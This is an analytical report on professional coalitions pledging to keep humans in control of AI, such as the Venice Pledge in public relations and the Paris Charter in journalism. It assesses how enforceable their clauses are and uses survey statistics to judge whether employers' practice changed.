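# Professional coalitions that pledge to keep humans in control of AI, and what they have changed

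## What the coalitions are, and what would count as changing practice

On 4 December 2026, King Charles III and representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia gathered in London for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for artificial intelligence. One is that humans must always be in control of it because the "stakes are ultimate", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

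Since 2023, groups in many professions have pledged, in varying words, that a human will stay in charge of AI. Public relations associations signed the Venice Pledge, journalists' organisations drew up the Paris Charter, and comparable groups have formed in hospitals, interpreting and tax. They are responding to AI systems that now draft press releases, translate leaflets and summarise medical notes. The client or patient often cannot tell whether a qualified person checked the result. Judging whether anyone works differently because of these pledges requires defining some terms first.

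### Pledges, codes, certificates and laws

A voluntary coalition is a group of organisations that adopt shared commitments without being legally required to. Many are multi-stakeholder, meaning their members include different kinds of groups, such as professional associations, employers, software vendors, users and researchers. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for instance, brings together more than 50 organisations from technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research.

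A coalition's founding members often help write its commitments. The information company Thomson Reuters set up the Trust in AI Alliance in January 2026, and its founding participants included senior engineering and product leaders from Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI (Bacudo, 2026, *Thomson Reuters unveils industry Trust in AI Alliance*). Those four companies sell the kind of system that the alliance wants to make trustworthy, so they have expertise but also an interest in how the alliance defines "trustworthy".

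A signatory is a person or organisation that has signed a pledge, whether or not they have acted on it. Individuals who take the Oxford Oath, which appears in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, promise to make their work "governable and an enabler of proper human judgement".

A professional body is an association that sets standards for an occupation and may be able to discipline its members. Some professional bodies have both a pledge and a code, and market research illustrates the difference. In September 2026 Esomar, the field's global membership body, launched an AI Alliance "with human judgement, transparency and trust at the centre". *Esomar Launches 'AI Alliance'* (Thomas, 2026) lists its three workstreams: ethics and quality; best practice; and events, training and awards. These workstreams offer members help, and researchers who take part accept no new duty.

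The profession's code works differently, because members can face complaints under it. The latest version, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), is mandatory for Esomar members and for members of any other association that adopts it. Researchers keep overall responsibility for their research "irrespective of the method, technique and technology applied", so they are still responsible for a faulty AI analysis. Local and international disciplinary processes back the code, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*. In India, where the national research society adopted the new code in December 2025, a Professional Standards Committee has handled adherence and discipline since 2020, according to Marketing Mind's *MRSI Adopts ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code, Tightens Ethics For An AI-driven Insights Industry* (2025). The existence of such committees doesn't show how often they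 punish anyone.

Certification means that an outside body has examined an organisation and found that it meets a published standard. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), an American media auditor, certifies publishers' use of AI, and its review covers areas including accountability and human oversight. Under the *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide*, a publisher with faults gets a reasonable time to fix them. Once AAM has verified every requirement, it issues a letter and adds the publisher to a list of certified companies, and the publisher may display a seal. ABC UK, a British auditor, became a partner in the scheme in October 2026, according to *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*. One weakness is that AAM now offers certification to all publishers as a membership benefit, so it examines its own members.

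A law binds everyone within its scope, including those who never agreed to it, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. In this report, an "enforceable duty" is any rule whose breach can bring a penalty from a regulator, a court or a professional body. A professional code therefore creates enforceable duties if the professional body actually disciplines members who break it, even though the code is not a law.

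New pledges do not always fit neatly into one of these classes. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim of the Dumfries House Principles "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". On the day of publication, LaCasse wrote in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it was unclear how binding the principles were.

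### What "human oversight" can mean

Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The declaration on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* states that people should have both the "authority and capacity" to do these things. For example, an editor who may reject any AI draft but has ninety seconds to read each one has the authority to oversee the AI but not the capacity.

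Keeping humans in control can mean several different working arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves or completes each output before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. For example, a translator might read every machine-translated leaflet before a hospital prints it. In a looser arrangement, a person oversees the process without approving each output. A newsroom might let software publish football results on its own while an editor reads one report in twenty and can switch the system off.

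Checking every text takes far longer than checking a sample. If a system produces 1,000 short texts a day and each check takes two minutes, reading all of them takes about 33 hours, or more than four people's working day, while reading one in twenty takes an hour and forty minutes. An editor who samples accepts missing most individual errors and hopes to catch patterns. Reading everything carries a different risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should lead one to reject it.

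People can also exercise control earlier, by deciding whether to use AI for a task at all. Teachers did so in *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), whose signatories "do not support the use of GenAI in education" and pledge to work accordingly. Most professional coalitions instead assume that members will use AI and need to use it well. A promise of human oversight that gives no further detail allows all three arrangements, so a firm that reads every output and a competitor that samples a few can both sign it in good faith.

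### The recurring commitments

Coalitions vary in length and tone, but the same five undertakings come up again and again.

- **A human takes the decision.** The declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans has it as "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems."
- **A named person is accountable.** In practice the wording tends to be broader than that. Global Alliance (2025), the international federation behind the Venice Pledge, holds both professionals and their organisations responsible for AI-assisted work "they produce, publish, and share", which leaves open who answers for a particular mistake.
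- **The organisation discloses its use of AI.** "Be clear about when and how AI is used" is the version by Deypurkaystha, Fintoni and Dzenkovska (2025), in *The Human-First Responsible AI Pledge*, a one-page British pledge for business leaders.
- **Staff receive training.** The same pledge has "Train and empower teams to question AI outputs and stay accountable", which is better than most because it states what the training is for.
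- **Someone tests the tools and keeps watching them.** Deypurkaystha and colleagues put this as "Test and monitor AI to reduce bias, harm, and unintended risks."

Few people would object to any of these pledges, which is part of the difficulty in judging whether they have changed practice. A firm could hold one lunchtime talk, run one test and add a line to its website, then claim with some justification to have kept the last three.

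### A clause an auditor could test

An outsider can check a commitment when its text states who must act, what they must do, by when, what proof they must keep, and what happens if they fail. When the Ditchley Foundation published its principles, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that putting them into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being equipped to intervene.

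Real clauses often pass part of the test. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, a market researcher who collects data with a synthetic persona (a digital imitation of a person) must tell participants so at the start of the research. The clause specifies who must act, what they must do and when, and the disciplinary process adds a possible consequence. An Australian government standard, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Summary table requirements*, has a numbered, required criterion to "Define human oversight and control mechanisms". An auditor can ask to see the definition, but it won't show whether the mechanism works or whether anybody uses it.

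Consequences for breaking a pledge are the part most often missing. American AI developers have agreed with a White House task force to set up internal safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. These commitments are specific and dated, but LaCasse reported that the penalties for missing them, if any, are unknown.

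At the vague end is a sentence from the 2025 text by Global Alliance, under which AI use in public relations "must be governed by human oversight and aligned with public interest". It has no actor, act or date. An invented replacement, for a public relations agency, might run like this:

> From 1 March 2027, an account director named in the agency's register checks any text drafted by an AI tool before the agency publishes it or sends it to a client. The director checks each factual claim against a source and signs a log entry listing the corrections. The agency keeps the log for two years. Each year an outside auditor draws fifty of these texts at random. If more than two lack a complete entry, the agency has sixty days to fix the problem, or the association removes it from the public list of signatories.

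The auditor would draw the fifty texts from the AI tool's usage records, because otherwise an agency could pass by never disclosing that AI wrote a draft. Even then, the log would show only that a director signed. To learn whether the director read the draft, the auditor would have to plant a few false claims and count how many remain in the signed versions.

There are reasons to keep the wording vague. An association with members in many countries has to write something that a national federation, a university and a two-person consultancy can all accept, and "account director" means nothing in some of them. Specific clauses also go out of date faster and probably reduce the number of signatories. The international text could sensibly state the broad aim, leaving the register, log and deadline to each national association's rules. The national rules would then be the place to look for a change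 in practice.

### How a pledge could change conduct, and how it could only signal

The simplest way for a coalition to change practice is to share guidance. A small firm with no lawyer or data specialist may want to supervise its AI tools but not know how, and a coalition can give it a checklist that a larger member paid to develop. This needs no enforcement, because the firm already wants to comply.

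Peer pressure works on less keen firms, because members who meet regularly learn what the others do and don't want to be the only one without a policy. Investors have tried to apply similar pressure from outside. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging AI transparency gap* (2025) counts 64 investors, together managing $11.3 trillion, who press technology companies on ethical AI, and reports how responsive individual companies have been.

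Reputation and buyers' demands give organizations a financial reason to keep their pledges. The Alliance for Audited Media (2026) cited research by the Local Media Association in which nearly 99% of news audiences expected human involvement when publishers use AI, though readers may still click on unsupervised articles. Buyers with contracts have more leverage, because a supplier that fails a client's purchasing condition can lose the job rather than just some goodwill. Advertising agencies among the Alliance's members want more validated publishers, according to MediaPost's *AAM Releases 'Ethical' AI Standards*. In market research, clients must ensure that the contractors they hire know the ICC/ESOMAR code and comply with it fully.

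Finally, a pledge can serve as a draft for later rules. Australia's voluntary guardrails for AI should make it easier for organisations to comply with "any potential future regulatory requirements", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*. Firms that expect a law have a reason to start early, though that reason weakens if the law is never passed. Legislators can also borrow wording that firms have already tried.

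Any of these can fail and leave only signalling, which means joining or pledging to show good intent, whether or not conduct changes. The risk is greatest with reputation. If customers can see a logo but not the work behind it, a careless firm earns the same credit as a careful one without paying for reviewers.

The Alliance for Audited Media markets its certification as a "trusted signal", which is fair to the extent that publishers with poor practices find the seal hard to get. When anyone can add a signature to a web page in two minutes, outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about which signatories supervise their AI, even if many of them do.

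### Adoption, implementation and outcome

Change can happen at three levels: an organisation accepts a text (adoption), working routines change (implementation), and results change for clients or the public (outcome). In the invented agency example above, the board votes to accept the clause, directors check drafts they used to approve without review, and fewer false claims reach readers.

Each level can occur without the next. Members of the Global Alliance (2026) reaffirm its AI principles whenever they renew their membership, so the adoption figure stays high whether or not they change how they work. Implementation can also fail to reduce errors. For example, directors may check every draft and catch nothing because the errors are in the sources they check against.

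Coalitions mostly report adoption because signatures are easy to count. A coalition could also survey its members' routines. The invented figures below show how many agencies had a person check every AI draft, among 100 that signed a pledge and 100 similar ones that did not.

| Invented example | Year before the pledge | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 signatories | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| 100 non-signatories | 25 | 43 | +18 |
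| Gap between the groups | 15 | 17 | +2 |

A press release could truthfully announce that checking among signatories rose by half, from 40 agencies to 60. But checking rose almost as much among agencies that signed nothing, perhaps because a widely reported AI blunder frightened the whole industry or because insurers began to ask questions. The non-signatories are the comparison group: similar organisations whose record helps to estimate what would have happened without the pledge. Subtracting their change from the signatories' change gives

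(60 − 40) − (43 − 25) = 2.

The pledge's apparent effect shrinks from twenty agencies to two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Looking only at the year after the pledge would also mislead, because signatories led by 17 agencies that year but had already led by 15 before anyone signed.

The subtraction assumes that without the pledge both groups would have changed by the same amount. Self-selection can make this assumption false. If agencies sign because they have just hired reviewers, their checking would have risen faster anyway, and the subtraction would wrongly attribute the effect of the hiring to the pledge. Non-signatories can also read a coalition's published guidance and copy it, which makes the pledge's effect look smaller than it was. Free-riders, who sign for the reputation and leave the work to others, lower the signatories' average.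 Researchers have measured both self-selection and free-riding in older pledges by doctors and chemical makers. To fill in the first column of the table, someone has to record what both groups do before the signing starts.

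## Public relations: the Venice Pledge

The Global Alliance for Public Relations and Communication Management, based in Switzerland, is an international confederation of public relations associations. In April 2024 its board approved principles for using AI responsibly. In May 2025 its European council and FERPI, the Italian federation, held a workshop in Venice. Member organisations updated the principles there and signed the Venice Pledge, which the Global Alliance (2025) called "a shared promise to integrate Responsible AI into the daily practice" of the profession. The board ratified the new text in June.

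The Global Alliance lists 23 organisations that took part in the Venice session. Most are professional associations, such as those of the United Kingdom, Nigeria, Finland and New Zealand, but the list also includes universities in Bangladesh and Peru and an American consultancy, Reputation Lighthouse. Practitioners can add their own names on the Alliance's website.

The board approved another revision in November 2026, when the Alliance held its world forum in Abuja, Nigeria. The Abuja Update moves the emphasis from "Responsible AI use to Responsible AI leadership", so communicators are now expected to advise their organisations on governing AI as well as use it carefully themselves. The 2025 definition of responsible AI mentioned human oversight and had AI deployed "to support, not replace, human judgment". The 2026 definition drops both phrases and puts human judgement and accountability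 "at the forefront of AI decisions". The drafters probably didn't mean this as a retreat, but it is hard to think of an arrangement that "at the forefront" would rule out, whereas "support, not replace" at least ruled out handing a whole job to a machine. The new definition also adds traceability, which would help reviewers if it leads agencies to record which texts came from an AI tool.

### What the principles require, and of whom

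The Global Alliance set out seven principles in the 2025 text. Three of them name nobody who has to act.

| Principle | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics First | Nobody named | AI use follows the ethics codes of the Alliance and its member associations |
| Human-Led Governance | Nobody named | People oversee AI use, in line with the public interest, and governance models cover a list of risks |
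| Personal and Organizational Responsibility | Practitioners and the organisations they represent | Answer for AI-assisted work, check facts, use trusted sources |
| Awareness, Openness, and Transparency | Nobody named | Audiences understand when and how AI is involved; AI outputs carry attribution |
| Education and Professional Development | Practitioners, associations and the Alliance | Practitioners keep learning about AI; the Alliance and its members offer guidelines and training |
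| Active Global Voice | Practitioners, associations and the Alliance | Guide organisations on responsible AI and help to shape its regulation |
| Human-Centered AI for the Common Good | Practitioners | Promote and use AI that benefits society, and watch for harm, inequality and environmental cost |

The pledge's promise of human control is in its Human-Led Governance principle, which has two sentences. The first requires human oversight in general terms, without specifying who must do what, or by when. The second says "governance models" should address eight subjects, including privacy, intellectual property, bias and the "autonomous decision-making process". On the last subject, the text asks only for a policy and sets no limit on what AI may do alone. An agency could let software answer journalists' emails without anyone reading them and still comply, as long as it had written something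 about autonomous decisions and could claim that someone oversees the process.

Under the responsibility principle, practitioners and their organisations answer for AI-assisted work "when duly empowered", a qualification that could matter in a dispute. Perhaps the drafters wanted to protect a junior press officer whose manager insists on a faulty tool. But anyone who can plausibly say that the decision was somebody else's could use the same wording as an excuse, and the pledge doesn't specify who would then be responsible.

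Disclosure is easier to check from outside. An auditor could take fifty press releases that an agency drafted with AI and count how many tell the reader so. The agency and the auditor would first have to agree on how much AI use requires disclosure, because the pledge sets no threshold that would separate translating a release with AI from only spell-checking it.

The people who signed also have limited power over how the work gets done. A press officer at a bank follows the bank's rules on AI, and the bank, which hasn't signed the pledge, decides which tools to buy and how long a review may take. The press officer may belong to a national association, which may belong to the Alliance, but neither body can make the bank hire a reviewer. The pledge can change practice there only if the press officer accepts it and then persuades the bank to follow it.

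### What happens to a member that breaks them

Members reaffirm the principles whenever they renew. The bylaws of the Global Alliance (2026) also require members to comply with its code of ethics and the decisions of its governing bodies. The bylaws let the board suspend a member immediately for failing to uphold ethical standards, though two-thirds of the votes at the next general meeting must confirm the suspension. Expulsion requires three-quarters of the votes at the general assembly, and an expelled member may reapply after six months.

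Neither the articles on discipline nor the sixteen principles in the ethics code mention AI. Anyone using them against an association that ignored the Venice Pledge would have to argue that the board's approval of the AI principles was a decision binding on members, or that the association had breached a general duty such as transparency, and either argument might work.

Getting a complaint heard would be harder. The Global Alliance describes itself in its *GA Policy Documents* (2026) as "not a regulator or enforcement body" and says it has no independent complaints system. A complainant must first go to the member association and wait for its findings. The Alliance's executive committee then decides whether to get involved, and it considers only matters serious enough to put the association's membership in doubt. The events must also have happened within the previous twelve months. Read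 literally, this time limit means an association could defeat a complaint by taking more than a year over its own inquiry. If a panel hears the case, it sends its findings to the complainant and the association. The complainant and the Alliance must keep the matter confidential, so the public might never learn of a breach unless the association chose to reveal it.

A member that hasn't paid its fees within 90 days of the first due date loses its membership status and rights.

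National associations decide whether to discipline individual practitioners. According to the Global Alliance's *Ethics Guidelines*, many prefer "education" to "enforcement", and practitioners can be held to account only if they belong to an association. Most don't. *Global Perspectives Report 2026* (Benecke and Nhedzi, 2026) gives membership figures and workforce estimates collected from associations on the Alliance's behalf. The British institute has 11,000 members in a workforce of about 80,000, or 14%. South Africa's has 624 in a workforce of about 20,000, or 3%. A public relations consultant who loses a membership can keep practising, unlike a doctor who loses a licence.

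People inside the profession have noticed this. A group of African associations launched a charter for the field in 2026, and their announcement, *Africa Declares A New Standard For Its Communications Profession* (2026), describes a profession "where ethical failures carry no professional consequence". The Alliance addressed the same problem at its Abuja forum in the Abuja Declaration, which covers responsible communication in general and is separate from the Abuja Update. Downs (2026) summarises the declaration's ten principles in *Abuja Declaration*. Under one, communicators should name the person who signs off AI work, "not just a human in the loop". That would remove much of the vagueness in Human-Led Governance, because a client could ask for the name and then ask that person what they checked.

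Another of the ten principles would "give standards real consequence". Downs is hesitant about it because such a standard "sits awkwardly in a profession that is not regulated". Adrian Cropley, the Alliance board member who led the drafting, expected this principle to be the contentious one.

### What the associations did after Venice

For their February 2026 study, Benecke and Nhedzi asked associations what they had done about the pledge. They received nine replies from eight countries.

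| Country | Who replied | Members | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Centre for Strategic Communication Excellence | 100 | "Yes" |
| Bangladesh | Bangladesh Public Relations Association | 238 | No discussion yet |
| Czech Republic | ASCOPA | 350 | Presented the pledge to the profession |
| Ireland | Not specified | 7,500 | "Talks" |
| Nigeria (two replies) | Nigerian Institute of Public Relations, Ondo State | 1,000 and 180 | Promotes responsible communication; teaches responsible AI use in its courses |
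| Philippines | PRSP | 60 | "Not applicable" |
| South Africa | PRISA | 624 | Put the seven principles into its revised code of ethics; set up a policy committee; is preparing template AI policies |
| United Kingdom | Chartered Institute of Public Relations | 11,000 | "Yes" |

Only PRISA, the Public Relations Institute of Southern Africa, reported changing a rule. This is a bigger step than signing, because an association can discipline members who break its code. PRISA isn't on the Alliance's list of organisations at the Venice session, so an association didn't have to attend the signing to act on the text.

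The evidence for the South African change is thin, though. PRISA itself reported the change, and the study's lead author appears to be PRISA's representative on the Alliance's board. The entry also includes no case in which the institute has used the new wording against a member, and it could use that wording only against those 624 people.

Attending the Venice session didn't guarantee action either. The Philippine society took part but answered "Not applicable" nine months later. Bangladesh's answer doesn't necessarily show a broken promise, because the Bangladeshi participant in Venice was a university, and the association that replied may never have promised anything. Australia's "Yes" came without detail from a training organisation that Cropley co-founded.

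The British institute also answered "Yes", and by June it had announced a guide to the seven principles and the dilemmas they raise (CIPR, 2026). The guide includes a checklist for assessing tools, handling data, reviewing outputs and deciding whether to publish, and non-members can use it too. It will mostly help agencies that already want to supervise their AI tools.

The Alliance has about 70 member associations, so nine replies are too few to show how common any of this is. Associations with something to report also had more reason to reply. Benecke and Nhedzi call uptake "uneven" and want the Alliance to provide implementation guides and shared ways of measuring progress.

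### What employers have in writing

The Global Alliance's two surveys give a closer view of practitioners' daily work. *Reimagining Tomorrow* (2025) surveyed 473 people between 18 February and 17 April 2025, just before the Venice workshop. *Reimagining Tomorrow 2026* (2026) surveyed 536 in April and May 2026, about a year after the workshop. The first survey can therefore serve as a baseline for the pledge, but not for the original principles, which the board had approved a year earlier.

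The share of respondents whose organisation has a responsible AI guideline, policy or framework rose from 39.4% to 47.0%, while the share whose organisation permits AI rose from 91.0% to 95.9%. So about half of the organisations that let staff use AI still have no written framework for it.

Having a framework doesn't mean having a rule about human oversight. In 2026 the Alliance asked respondents with a framework what it covers. About three-quarters chose ethics and law, and nearly as many chose governance and standards. Only about a third chose human oversight. Multiplying the two shares gives

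0.47 × 0.33 ≈ 0.155.

About 15% of respondents work in an organisation that has written provisions for human oversight of AI. That is fewer than 60 of the roughly 380 people who answered the framework question.

The true figure could be higher, since some frameworks may cover oversight under governance, and an editor can check every draft without a policy. The figure could also overstate oversight at the organisations it counts, because a framework that copied the Alliance's own sentence on human oversight would qualify, and that sentence doesn't require employees to do anything specific.

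AI agents make the gap more serious. They can carry out several steps on their own, such as drafting a reply to a complaint and posting it. Among respondents' organisations, 30.9% already use or are piloting them, but only 14% of existing frameworks cover them. In 65.0% of cases, the communications team has no part in overseeing the agents. Another department may oversee them, but a communications team that isn't involved can hardly keep the promise its association signed.

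Disclosure falls well short of the pledge. A quarter of respondents (25.4%) work in organisations that use AI and tell nobody, inside or outside. Organisations tell both employees and outsiders in 20.9% of cases and only outsiders in 5.9%, so clients or the public are told in 26.8% of cases. Yet 64.5% of respondents said that their organisation communicates its "responsible AI approach" to stakeholders, a group that can include its own employees. Many organisations evidently find it easier to talk about their approach to AI than to tell readers when AI helped write a text.

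Responsibility for ethical AI use is similarly unsettled. In 20.3% of organisations nobody is formally responsible, so a lapsed review step can go unnoticed. Another 8.5% of respondents don't know who is responsible. The technology department most often has the responsibility, at 25.6%, compared with 10.4% for communications.

### Testing the 7.6-point rise

The increase in frameworks is the Global Alliance's main evidence of progress in how organisations govern AI, so it deserves a closer look. Chance alone could produce some difference between two samples. If both were random samples, the 95% margin of error on the rise would be

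1.96 × √(0.394 × 0.606 / 473 + 0.470 × 0.530 / 380) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. The real rise could then lie anywhere between about 1 point and 14. The formula uses 380 for the second year because about that many people answered the question, out of 536 who took part. It assumes that all 473 answered in 2025. If a similar proportion skipped the question that year, the bottom of the range falls almost to zero.

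The Alliance got a weaker result from a nearly identical question, which asked how organisations support their staff and included "responsible AI guidelines or policy" among the possible answers. The share choosing that answer rose from 33.0% to 37.4%, a gain of 4.4 points with a margin of error of about 6.5, so it could easily be chance. In 2026 the shares were 47.0% on the first question and 37.4% on this one, though almost the same people answered both. This gap of 9.6 points, which presumably comes from the wording, is larger than the year's rise on either question.

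The sample's regional mix also changed a good deal between the surveys, and frameworks are far more common in some regions than in others.

| Region | Share of 2025 sample | Share of 2026 sample | Had a framework in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 31.7% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Asia-Pacific | 9.4% | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 13.0% | 9.1% | 87.5% |
| Europe, Middle East and North Africa | 27.4% | 14.2% | 56.1% |
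| North America | 15.1% | 21.8% | 60.5% |
| South and Central America | 3.4% | 3.8% | 60.0% |

Applying the 2025 regional shares to the 2026 rates (31.7% of Africa's 25.8%, plus 9.4% of Asia-Pacific's 44.3%, and so on) removes the effect and gives a total of about 50%. That is about three points higher than the reported 2026 figure, so the change in regional mix made the rise look smaller and did not cause it.

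The reweighted figure depends heavily on Australia and New Zealand, where only 32 people answered. If the true rate there were 60%, the total would drop back to about 47%. Even then, the regional mix wouldn't explain the increase.

Seniority might explain some of it. People with more than fifteen years in the profession made up 46.4% of the first sample and 55.9% of the second. Senior staff are more likely to know that a policy exists, and they often wrote it. The Alliance lists this shift among the survey's limitations and thinks it may have raised the figures for ethical confidence and involvement in governance.

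Respondents also chose to take part, and people who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do. The 47.0% figure is therefore likely too high for the profession as a whole. Because volunteers answered in both years, this bias would produce a rise only if the second year's volunteers cared more than the first year's. That is possible, since the Alliance has spent a year promoting the subject.

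The reported ages of the frameworks are another reason for doubt. In the 2026 survey, only 21.9% of those with a framework said it was more than eighteen months old. That is about 10% of all organisations (0.219 × 0.47), so about 10% should have had a framework in the autumn of 2024. But the first survey found that 39.4% had one in early 2025. If both surveys were right, the share almost quadrupled in about half a year and then grew by less than eight points in the next twelve months, which is hard to believe.

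The most likely explanation is the Alliance's wording of the options. The option for frameworks aged six to eighteen months also described them as "still being refined", so people with an older framework under revision may have picked it. Whatever the cause, the ages can't show that employers wrote their frameworks in response to the Venice Pledge.

Even if the rise is real, the pledge may not have caused it. The Alliance did not publish separate results for respondents whose associations had signed the pledge, so they cannot be compared with other respondents. Employers also had many other reasons to write AI policies that year, including the spread of AI tools.

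The Alliance sponsored the pledge and also ran the surveys. Its two partners, the Centre for Strategic Communication Excellence and Reputation Lighthouse, took part in the Venice session, and their founders, Cropley and Bonnie Caver, sit on the Alliance's board. They published unflattering results and a frank list of limitations, so there is little reason to suspect the numbers, but their ties to the pledge may have affected which questions they asked. An independent researcher would probably have asked whether respondents' associations had signed, and whether anyone checks AI drafts before publication.

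The surveys' best evidence of change is in training. The share of organisations that teach employees about AI rose from 32.7% to 45.6%, a gain of 12.9 points, which is about twice the margin of error. Education is one of the seven principles, and associations can provide it themselves. Industry associations were also the most common source of guidance on responsible AI, used by 61.9% of respondents, up from 54.8%. A professional association could bring about changes like these, but the surveys don't prove that the pledge caused them.

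In *From Adoption to Accountability*, Cropley (2026) sees "real momentum in a short period" and says the profession is moving, though "not swiftly, and not uniformly". That description is fair for the training figures but generous for the frameworks. Nobody can tell yet whether it fits human oversight, because the Alliance first included oversight among the survey answers in 2026.

Cropley's main worry is that only 8.6% of communications teams lead their organisation's AI governance, and the Abuja Update asks the profession to take more of that role. More influence would benefit the profession and might benefit the public, but an organisation whose communications director runs the AI committee can still publish unchecked drafts.

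## Journalism: the Paris Charter on AI

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international press-freedom organisation, began work on an ethical charter for AI in journalism in July 2023. It convened a commission of journalists and AI specialists chaired by Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The World Association of News Publishers, WAN-IFRA (2023), reported that the commission had 21 members from 13 countries when the association joined the drafting in July. The final commission had 32 members from 20 countries. On 10 November 2023, RSF and 16 partner organisations published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism at the Paris Peace Forum.

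A few of the 32 members came from newsrooms, including the global news director of Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the president of the broadcaster Arte, according to the membership list that the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), a partner, published. Most came from press-freedom groups, training bodies, journalists' associations and universities. Most of the partner organisations were also of these types.

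An outlet that adopts the Paris Charter can keep its commitment more easily than a press officer who accepts the Venice Pledge, because the outlet chooses its own AI tools and sets its own deadlines. But most of the organisations that signed the charter don't run a newsroom, so the signing itself changed little. *Why the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism is important* (Boering, 2023) records that Christophe Deloire, then RSF's secretary-general, called on reporters, editors and news organisations to adopt the principles and "to implement them in what they do".

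Deloire and two commission members argued that quality journalism can't beat social media at grabbing attention, so it has to earn attention through "trust, authenticity and human experience" (Beckett, Deloire and Marcus, 2024). That gives outlets a commercial reason to keep people in charge.

### Which clauses an outsider could check

Four of the charter's ten clauses relate most directly to human control. The second gives priority to human agency. *Charte sur les usages de l’IA* (2025), the code of the French fact-checking site Les Surligneurs, keeps nearly all of the charter's wording and explains what this involves. Editorial teams define the goals, scope and conditions of use of each AI system, monitor its effects continuously, and can switch it off at any time.

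This is much more specific than the Venice Pledge's sentence on human oversight. An auditor could ask an editor for the written conditions covering the headline generator, then ask to see someone turn it off. Readers couldn't check this way because outlets don't have to publish the conditions. Outlets may also let software publish text that nobody has read, as long as people chose this deliberately, watch the results and can stop it.

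Under Clause 3, AI systems should undergo "an independent, comprehensive, and thorough evaluation involving journalism support groups", as quoted by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news. The evaluation must show that the system adheres to the core values of journalistic ethics. An outsider could easily ask whether an evaluation report exists, but would struggle to judge whether it was good enough, because the charter doesn't name an evaluator, a test or a pass mark. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a transcription program to respect impartiality. The charter calls for a clear system of accountability when a tool falls short, but doesn't describe one.

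Under clause 4 of the charter, outlets are accountable for everything they publish and assign responsibility for AI systems to people in advance. The commitment on content adds little, since publishers are already legally responsible for what they publish. Assigning responsibility for AI systems would help if outlets published the names of those responsible, but the charter doesn't require them to.

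Under clause 5, outlets should tell the audience, alongside the content, about any AI use with a "significant impact" on its production or distribution. As with the Venice Pledge, people will disagree about the threshold. Outlets should also keep a public record of the AI systems they use and have used, with the purpose, scope and conditions of each. This is the easiest commitment in the charter to check, because anyone can look for the record on the outlet's website.

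Large broadcasters can evidently do this. Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d’engagements et d’usages de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) sets out the AI tools it uses and prohibits staff from generating text, audio, graphics or video from scratch, with exceptions such as programmes that teach people about AI. Outlets could also label individual items. IPTC has added codes to its photo and video standards that mark a file as created or edited by AI, so software could count the labelled files on a site, though it would miss any that the outlet left unlabelled.

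### Objections from publishers and from journalists

WAN-IFRA helped draft the charter but declined to endorse it. According to WAN-IFRA, its chief executive, Vincent Peyrègne, said the ten points were "generally welcomed as an initial framework", but he objected to clause 3. He argued that companies should choose their own AI systems, since they have their own editorial criteria and commercial considerations and bear final legal responsibility for what they publish. He thought it neither realistic nor desirable to leave this decision to "an undetermined external body". Martha Ramos, who represented WAN-IFRA on the commission, added that AI was changing too fast for prior evaluation and that the requirement could interfere with publishers' internal policies.

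Ramos's point about speed is strong. An evaluation covers one version of a tool, and suppliers can replace that version without asking. A 2025 study of 16 AI tools' terms of service found that most contracts let the developer change the terms without notice, according to *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a 2026 review of 30 research papers by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). "Undetermined" is also fair, because the charter names no evaluator.

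The argument from legal responsibility is weaker. A company can commission an outside assessment and still make the decision itself, as publishers do when they hire auditors. But Clause 3 goes further, because a tool that fails to "robustly demonstrate" its ethics presumably can't be used, which would give the evaluator something close to a veto. A clause under which outlets obtained and published an assessment but made the decision themselves might have kept WAN-IFRA's support.

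Publishers also lost something by rejecting the clause. CNTI found that newsroom policies rarely cover buying AI tools and are poorly equipped to catch subtle biases in tools from outside suppliers, such as a translation program's assumption that doctors are men. An editor may never notice this bias from reading one translated article. Finding it takes a test on something like ten thousand sentences, which few newsrooms can run alone.

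WAN-IFRA instead reaffirmed its support for the Global Principles for Artificial Intelligence, which News/Media Alliance (2023), an American publishers' association, had released with 25 other organisations on 6 September 2023. The principles set out duties for companies that develop, operate and deploy AI systems. According to the summary in *Global Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (Peyrègne, 2023), these companies should respect publishers' intellectual property, license their content, disclose in detail what they trained on and credit the original source.

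Most of this protects publishers from AI companies, and none of it requires an editor to check anything. But one provision is that deployers should ensure AI-generated content is "accurate, correct and complete", and a newspaper that prints AI-written articles is arguably a deployer. Read literally, that provision is stricter than anything in the Paris Charter, although the publishers probably had chatbots in mind.

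The European Newspaper Publishers' Association signed the Global Principles, but its position on the charter is unclear. Boering's launch-day post lists the association and the European Broadcasting Union as charter partners, though neither appears in GIJN's list or in the one that accompanies the European Federation of Journalists' *EFJ and 16 partners support Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*. They may have withdrawn late, or the post may have been wrong. Without the association, no charter partner represents newspaper publishers, who would have had to pay for the evaluations.

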